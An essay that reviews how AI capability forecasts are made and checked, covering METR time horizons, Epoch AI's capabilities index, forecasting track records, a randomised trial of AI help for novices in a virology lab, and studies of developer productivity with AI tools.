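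*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded time horizons from METR's revised task set, Time Horizon 1.1. The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as accessed in October 2026.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
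| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that its growth might have sped up since 2024.

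The curve assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

An easy stretch of tasks could make progress look faster than it was, but it doesn't explain the recent acceleration, which came later. The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, which lie roughly at the two ends of that stretch. From o1 to Opus 4.6 it doubled about every three and a half months, on tasks that are harder according to Fithian's curve. Even if the horizon for Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of METR's interval, the doubling time would be just under five months.

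Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, doubts that the horizon means much, objecting that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR accepts much of the first point. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times, like new hires, have no prior knowledge of the project. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* says that a specialist might be up to ten times faster, and reports that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real work inside AI companies.

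If the people METR timed were slower than specialists by the same factor on every task, all the horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, so a forecast for specialist-level work could have the right growth rate and still be more than a year too early. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but different horizons in areas such as self-driving and computer use, though with less robust data. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

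### How Epoch AI combines many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the fact that tests overlap. Some models took both an old test and its harder successor, so their results show how much harder the new one is. In the method that Ho, Denain and colleagues describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

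where $\sigma$ is an S-curve from 0 to 1, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply it separates models. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and 5% on a hard one, and model B scores 95% and 50%. If both tests have the same $\alpha$, the gap in capability between A and B equals the gap in difficulty between the tests. A third model, C, scores 95% on the hard test. By the formula, C is as far above B as B is above A, and would score 99.7% on the easy test. A forecaster with only the easy test would see a gain of 45 points and then a gain of less than 5, and might conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

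The best score on Epoch AI's scale rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a recent pace of 14 to 16 points a year. The units are arbitrary, so a forecast of when a model will reach 170 means little without a description of what a model with that score can do. Naam mentions that, among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months.

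The conversion's accuracy depends on the models used to make it. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful models can do tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. Todd got this estimate from Anthropic's own version of the index, but METR could check the conversion only for much shorter tasks.

### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. Getting there from 16 hours takes

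$$\log_2(167/16) \approx 3.4$$

doublings. How long that takes depends on which part of the record the forecaster uses. METR's January 2026 figures give a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196.5 days since 2019. The table counts from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos. Its last column starts from that model's 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, the reading that nearly overtook an expert panel's year-end forecast.

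| Doubling time | One-month tasks at 50% success | One-month tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 300 days (January 2027) | 510 days (August 2027) |
| 131 days | 440 days (June 2027) | 750 days (April 2028) |
| 196.5 days | 665 days (January 2028) | 1,130 days (April 2029) |

The forecasts span more than two years, even though all of them extrapolate METR's results and none allows for noise. The 50% dates could also be somewhat too late even if the trend holds, because 16 hours was a lower bound for Mythos.

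In the old task set, the tasks Opus 4.5 could complete with 50% reliability were about ten times as long as those it could complete with 80% reliability, a gap of 3.4 doublings.

The two horizons can also show different amounts of recent progress. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong discussion, lists GPT-5's horizons on the old tasks as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. So between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes.

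Part of that contrast may come from how the curve is fitted. METR (2026) explains that its formula has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately. If a model gets better at the hardest tasks and does equally well on the rest, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon. A lower 80% horizon therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less reliable on short tasks.

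### When the test changes or runs out

In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to its test suite and removed flawed ones. Its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. This made the trend steeper, and the estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days (METR, 2026). The revision alone brings the forecast for one-month tasks forward by more than two months.

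METR thinks that the new tasks probably follow a slightly different pattern of difficulty. The new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval, but METR says this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes the effect of drawing an entirely new set of tasks and most of the actual tasks were unchanged. In March METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At 89 days per doubling, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress.

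A longer-lasting problem is the shortage of difficult tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes to estimate the model's 50% point, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. The 95% interval for its 50% point ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval spans 3.6 doublings, slightly more than the distance from 16 hours to a working month.

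When a test has few tasks hard enough to distinguish the best models, each one has a large effect on the results. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time and pointed out that passing one or two more would significantly raise a model's measured time horizon. Most were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning tasks, which test skills that developers train for anyway. Developers could therefore raise the measured horizon without targeting METR's tests, and the gain might not carry over to other work.

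When METR added Mythos in May 2026, it warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust. A forecaster who ends a trend line with such a measurement lets the least certain point strongly influence the slope.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people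 at scoring philosophical arguments.

Those results matter for any threshold that involves research. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it can't check a choice of research direction in the same way. A forecaster who extrapolates from checkable tasks to the automation of research assumes that models' judgement will keep up with their performance on those tasks, which it hasn't done so far.

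Scores also depend on the software around the model. On the same day, the ARC Prize Foundation recorded scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 of 63% with its standard set-up and 99.9% with a set-up that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. An analyst who took July's score from one set-up and September's from the other would see a jump that came partly from better software and partly from a better model.

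### Trend forecasts that met their results

Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how much the choice of trend matters. In January, her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised that in case progress had sped up. Then METR measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the forecast already felt much too conservative. Mythos passed her 20th percentile in May.

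She started from Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which had a time horizon of roughly five hours. If that horizon doubled every 196.5 days, it would reach about 20 hours by the end of 2026. Doubling every 131 days would bring it to 41 hours, and doubling every 89 days to about 110. METR published the 89-day figure two weeks after she made her forecast, but the earlier estimate of 109 days would have given more than 60 hours. She considered the faster trend and gave it little weight, which was reasonable when it rested on so few models.

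Another forecast that was too late concerned the time horizon of models that answer without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* gave a median prediction that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra gets nearly all the test tasks right, but even the bottom of its wider range, 8 minutes, is above the level predicted for 2028.

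The UK AI Security Institute first estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. It then cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models exceeded even that trend. Over two years, task length would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

Some people expected much faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding reasonably compelling arguments that developers would make very fast progress that year by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Such progress might have brought the 50% horizon to eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached about a quarter of that. The first model METR measured above eight hours was Opus 4.6, six months later.

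The AI 2027 scenario included a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. In the LessWrong discussion of GPT-5, one reader noted that this curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. Mythos was still below four hours in May 2026. Another reader pointed out that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 75% at that point and 80.9% at the end of the year.

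In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six ways of predicting benchmark scores on 38 language models. They then made forecasts using a method that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, and its benchmark score from that rating. The Elo rating is based on people's votes between pairs of answers. They forecast that by the start of 2026 the best AI systems would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, and simpler set-ups 54%.

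The 87% forecast was about six points too high. The researchers had warned that it might be too low, because their method ignored the recent gains from letting models reason for longer. Their forecast was still slightly closer than the AI Digest survey's median of 88%, and it came from a formula anyone could check.

A percentage on a test is also easier to get nearly right than a time horizon. SWE-bench scores can't go above 100%, so the actual score can't be far above a high forecast, whereas a time horizon can double any number of times. An error of six points on SWE-bench is therefore weak evidence of how well the same method would predict when AI models will be able to do one-month tasks.

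These examples are too selective to show whether trend forecasts are usually too early or too late, and most depend on METR's data. But they suggest that a forecaster should compare trends from several periods, since the long-run trend was too slow for 2026 and the most aggressive curve was too fast for 2025. The period that fits best can also change. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year but expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and developers could no longer expand it so quickly.

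### Seven models with both numbers

Costa tried to assemble the data needed to predict a model's horizon from its training compute rather than its release date, and found that the public record doesn't contain them. Only seven of the 62 AI systems in his sample, which runs to August 2026, have both a compute estimate and a METR horizon.

| | Systems | With a compute estimate | With a METR horizon |
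|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 |
| Open-weight (anyone can download the model) | 35 | 35 | 0 |

One reason for the gaps is that companies with closed models have stopped disclosing compute, and the sample contains no compute estimate for any closed model released in 2026. The other reason is that METR has focused mainly on the leading closed models. METR has tested a few open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1, so the zero for open-weight models applies only to Costa's sample. A forecaster who treats the missing values as random assumes that secretive companies turn compute into ability at the same rate as open ones.

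Results from seven systems can fall close to a line, but we can't tell from them what caused the trend, because compute, algorithms, data and testing methods all changed together over the period.

Linking an old test to a new one has a similar problem. Costa compared six models that had taken both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, a one-point gain on MMLU corresponded to a gain of 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. The ratio was almost 2 on a logarithmic scale and close to 1 on the log-odds scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The choice of scale therefore affects how fast progress appears to be when the two series are joined. Costa calculates that the METR comparison, which had seven models, would need about 31 to detect a 10% change in slope reliably.

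METR's time-horizon programme supplied 73% of the quantitative results in Costa's sample, so its funding and its access to models matter to anyone who uses its trend. METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies, but AI companies give it free computing credits and let it test their models. Nothing suggests that this has biased its published horizons. The practical risk is that a flaw in METR's tasks goes undetected, because there is no other programme of similar length to check them against.

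Costa recommends running a fixed group of models on every version of a test and having several laboratories repeat the measurements. A forecast should also state which test version and set-up it covers, and include a backtest whose rules the forecaster set beforehand.

### Models that the public series leaves out

A trend in released models covers only the models that companies have chosen to sell. In the autumn of 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and saw data on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises their report of 5 November, which found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to help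 from AI.

The speed-up is much less clear in the public series. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

If horizon growth sped up in proportion to the index, models would reach one-month tasks in about 160 days instead of 300, or in 110 to 200 days within METR's interval. But the scores come from well-specified tests, the kind of task on which METR's later update found models strongest. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Naam points to the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both accounts could be partly right if Anthropic spent the money on experiments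 and staff instead of larger training runs. The cause matters for a forecast because help from AI might keep increasing by itself, while spending has to stop growing at some point.

Outsiders can't settle this with the published evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said was proprietary and could help competitors. One sceptic replied that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

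### RAND's case for reassessment triggers

Because these indicators are so noisy, governments need to decide in advance how they will respond when one changes. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers based on observable events. Their examples include AI completing multiweek software projects without help and AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios.

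Sarma and colleagues want the response to forecasts to depend on the field. In their view, safety measures should be based on whether a new capability changes actual risks, for example by favouring attackers over defenders in cybersecurity. They think help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are observed, and that investment in innovation should continue regardless of the forecasts.

Problems with the measurements are a good reason not to make the response to a crossed threshold automatic. Suppose a law imposed restrictions once a model's 50% horizon reached 40 hours. METR's best estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but 40 was well inside the uncertainty interval, so regulators could not have been sure whether the model had reached the limit. An older model could also cross a limit because METR changed its tasks; one such change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. And if the law had specified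 80% success instead of 50%, the restrictions would have come about seven months later, assuming the horizon doubles every 89 days.

A reassessment is much less burdensome than a mistaken restriction, so planners can set its trigger low and accept more false alarms. But officials often do nothing when they have that option. A trigger that only starts a discussion protects people only if someone has prepared possible responses and has the authority to use them.

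Sarma and colleagues warn that annual reviews will be too slow if the most important capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. In a year, the time horizon grows 3.6-fold if it doubles every 196.5 days and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Sarma and colleagues suggest continuously tracking several indicators, including time horizons, scores on privately held tests and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them.

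Time horizons and the capabilities index both rely heavily on coding and mathematics, so they could rise while the models' judgement lags behind. Researchers' accounts are a different kind of evidence, but they can also be badly wrong. In METR's informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, while Anthropic's index was rising only about twice as fast as before.

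Sarma and colleagues think the indicator most relevant to sudden gains is how much AI is speeding up AI research. They expected AI companies, which are best placed to measure this, to be reluctant to share the figures because of competition. Anthropic gave the same reason for its redactions.

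## From test scores to results in laboratories and workplaces

METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index measure how well AI models do on tests. Governments and companies usually want to know about practical effects, such as whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon or would let a company release twice as much software. Using a test score to answer these questions assumes that the practical ability arrives at about the same time as the score. Researchers have checked this assumption in biology and software by giving people AI models and measuring what those people accomplished.

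### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, developed the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions require working out why a laboratory experiment failed and how to fix it, which virologists don't learn from textbooks alone. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts took portions of the test and averaged 22%. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties.

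A few months before o3 came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the median answer as after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 matched the top team by April 2025.

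The respondents expected the models to take more than five years to reach the threshold, but it took a few months. Their task was harder than extrapolating a score. FRI measured the virologists' performance only after collecting the forecasts, so the respondents had to guess both how high the threshold was and how fast the models were approaching it.

The median expert also put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. So the experts treated the test as an indicator of what people could do with AI in the real world. The next study tested part of that link.

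### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial in a working laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use any language model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

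The participants worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but with only nine successes in total, the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

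The AI group appears to have made more partial progress. In the cell-culture task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that the true effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered. It is still the best available estimate, and it makes a large effect unlikely for these users and these models.

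### What forecasters expected of the trial

FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives their median predictions. The last column shows the ratio between the two predicted rates.

| | Completed the core tasks, internet only | Completed the core tasks, with language models | Ratio |
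|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasts for the AI group were clearly too high. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have finished, but only four did. Even if it had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, the probability of four or fewer finishing would have been less than 1%. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet group fits the result much better, since five successes instead of nine could be due to chance.

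The trial says much less about the ratios. A ratio of 2.3 is still just inside the interval, so the median respondent may have been roughly right about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances and wrong about how good those chances were to begin with. The virologists were furthest off on both success rates, but their ratio of 1.3 is almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives for the three core tasks. They mainly overestimated novices. (These are ratios of group medians, so no single respondent need have believed them.)

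The superforecasters came closest on the success rates, though the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. In the XPT, superforecasters had also expected less from AI than the experts did, but that made them less accurate. A general tendency to predict small effects could explain both results, since it would make superforecasters more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others.

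The survey's median respondent also gave a 0.3% chance of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028. By the time of the survey, o3 had already matched the top team of virologists, which the earlier experts had said would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%. The two groups had different members, and the second may have counted on safeguards, which the earlier experts thought could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. But people seem to have worried more about the crossing when it was hypothetical than after it happened.

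After Parry and colleagues told respondents the results, the median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents also forecast the AI group's success rate in a repeat of the trial. The median forecast was 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030, and the middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a trial of the same size, the result would fall in that range only if exactly five people succeeded. Respondents had seen each other's forecasts, which partly explains why they agreed so closely. They may also have anchored on the original result of four successes in 77, from which the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

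### Hands, advice and users

Language models outscored virologists on troubleshooting questions in the same year that they failed to give novices a measurable advantage in the laboratory. The usual explanation is tacit skill, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A novice who has read a model's description of how to handle a delicate sample still has to do it. It fits this explanation that novices with and without access to a model named YouTube, where they could watch someone else do the work, as their most helpful resource.

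The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends so much on tacit skill, but more than half of the novices without AI managed it, and AI seems to have helped most with that task. The models did worse at molecular cloning, where participants had to choose the right materials from a long list. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner but were no more likely to request the right materials, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

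In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed transcripts of the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit skill was not the only barrier. They also report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. If bad advice was the main problem, participants in a repeat of the trial with newer models should do better, and the forecast of 7% may be too low.

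SecureBio, which wrote the virology test, has taken a position in this argument. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), its scientists argue that society relies too much on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which is worth considering but doesn't measure what novices can do.

Wrong advice is less surprising given the virology scores. The test is so hard that a model can beat experts without being reliable. In May 2026 the latest models answered 55–61% of the questions correctly, far above the experts' 22%, but they still got about four in ten wrong. A model can therefore cross a threshold defined as "better than experts" and still be too unreliable to help with a long procedure in which every step has to work. The questions also came from experts, who knew which details to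 include. A novice whose experiment has failed may not notice the detail that matters, or know to mention it.

The third explanation is the user's ability. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks that can be done entirely on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a lot of correct information was lost between the model's answer and the novice's. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%.

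Participants in the laboratory trial may have lost information in the same way. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though many of their problems were visible. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group came to think the models were helping them less, while the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped. Heavier users of AI did not do significantly better at cell culture, but the interval is so wide that practice with AI could have mattered a lot or not at all.

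The main evidence that AI helps more with digital biology than with physical work is the contrast between a 4.16-fold gain on a computer and a 1.4-fold gain in a laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also suggests this conclusion. The intervals for the two estimates are close but do not overlap. However, a ratio has less room to grow when people already do well without help. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so AI could not have multiplied that success rate by more than 1.8.

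### No newer laboratory result yet

All this evidence about physical work comes from models that are now more than a year old. Participants started with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only after nearly three-quarters of the trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants only four hours of training in using AI, and they warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

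As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a newer completed trial, and the September 2026 review still relies on the mid-2025 results for laboratory work. The AI company Reflection ran a smaller study of its Beam model, in which 20 participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus but did no laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using a rival model, Kimi K3. The company says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

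When nearly everyone scores zero, a study can't show which model is better or whether either is dangerous. The Active Site trial had a milder version of this problem. Realistic tasks are very hard, so researchers who use them risk learning little. They would learn more from an easier task, but about something less important.

### Developers who were slower with AI

Software offers more evidence because companies and code-hosting sites log much of what developers do. By early 2025, AI models did well on software benchmarks and seemed to speed developers up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI.

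In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on large projects they regularly worked on. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast that AI would make the developers faster. The developers had expected this too, and still believed afterwards that it had.

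In these forecasts, as in the laboratory ones, people who knew that models did well on tests overestimated how much the models would help in practice.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include a small slowdown. METR calls the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they held back certain tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too.

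Experiments underestimate how much time AI saves when developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of all tasks and 60% on the other half, or 35% on average. If developers hold back half of the second kind, the experiment will measure a saving of only about 27%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. The refusals don't prove this on their own, because developers in the first experiment felt faster with AI when they were slower.

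Field trials of useful technologies generally have this problem. The comparison needs people willing to go without the technology, and such people become harder to find as it improves.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software firm that had set itself a capability threshold. In June 2025 its chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' productivity within twelve months, as measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are bundles of code changes accepted into a product. The firm put no limit on how much AI its developers could use.

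It reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI did not cause all of this increase, since the company was also changing in other ways. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

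The researchers found little sign that developers had inflated the number, for example by splitting one change into several. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and developers produced more new features as well as more bug fixes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Code review did change, as each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to review. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and human reviewers more often approved a change without comment. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is reassuring, but that measure misses faults that nobody has found yet. Whether the company became twice as productive depends on how good the automated reviews are, which the target metric does not measure.

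The gains also depended on the age of the code. After adopting AI, developers submitted 44% more pull requests in projects started since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The age of the code and the weaker tools of early 2025 may help explain why developers gained nothing in METR's first experiment, which used established projects.

### More code than software

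*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, through three generations of AI tools. The first suggested code as people typed, the second worked alongside them, and the third worked alone on assigned tasks. The table shows how much each kind of output grew among developers who adopted all three. A commit is one saved set of changes, and a release is a version ready for people to use.

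| Output | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Measuring lines of code would suggest a dramatic improvement, while counting releases would suggest a moderate one. The effect disappears in app usage. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

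They attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to decide what to build, check it and release it, and a faster first stage mostly lengthens the queue at the next one. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, and Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version of their model shows what that means. Let $X$ be the amount of code relative to before, keep human effort fixed at its old level, and give the two equal weight. Output is then

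$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and an infinite amount would raise it by only 26%. Output would double if the amount of code doubled and people also became twice as fast at everything else. The equal weights are invented, and the full model has several stages, but any version with such a low elasticity has a similar ceiling. A forecaster who extrapolates from the stage that AI speeds up most will expect results much too early.

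But this limit can change. The company that He and colleagues studied hit this bottleneck and got past it by having AI do most of the reviewing.

Demirer and colleagues could not randomise who adopted the tools, and their data leave out most software that companies build for their own use. They also can't say why usage of new apps hasn't grown. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need time to find them.

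### Slow crossing or invalid indicator

If test scores are high but practical results are poor, the practical ability may just need more time to develop, which would make the test a useful early indicator with a long lead time. Or the test may measure something that makes little difference in practice, and models could reach 100% without novices' results improving. One laboratory trial isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it shows how much AI helped at only one level of test performance. A forecaster needs to know whether the help grows as scores rise.

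Repeating the trial with newer models and the same number of participants would probably be inconclusive. Suppose the true success rates were 6.6% without AI and 11% with it, the level the median forecaster expects in 2030. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 650 people in each group, more than eight times as many as in 2025. They would need far fewer if they measured how many steps each person completes, or chose tasks that about half of novices can finish.

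Comparing several models in one trial would also help. If some novices used a model from 2025 and others used one from 2026, and the second group got further, that would be direct evidence that better scores mean more practical help. Reflection's study had this form, but its task was too hard for the comparison to work.

Two experiments could help distinguish between the explanations for the gap. In the first, researchers could give one group of novices a model's advice after an expert had checked it, and give another group unchecked advice. If the first group still failed, hands-on skill would be the barrier, and more accurate models would not change much. If only the first group succeeded, wrong advice would be holding the others back, and the gap should close as models improve. The second experiment would give the same model to novices and trained biologists to show how much the results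 depend on the user.

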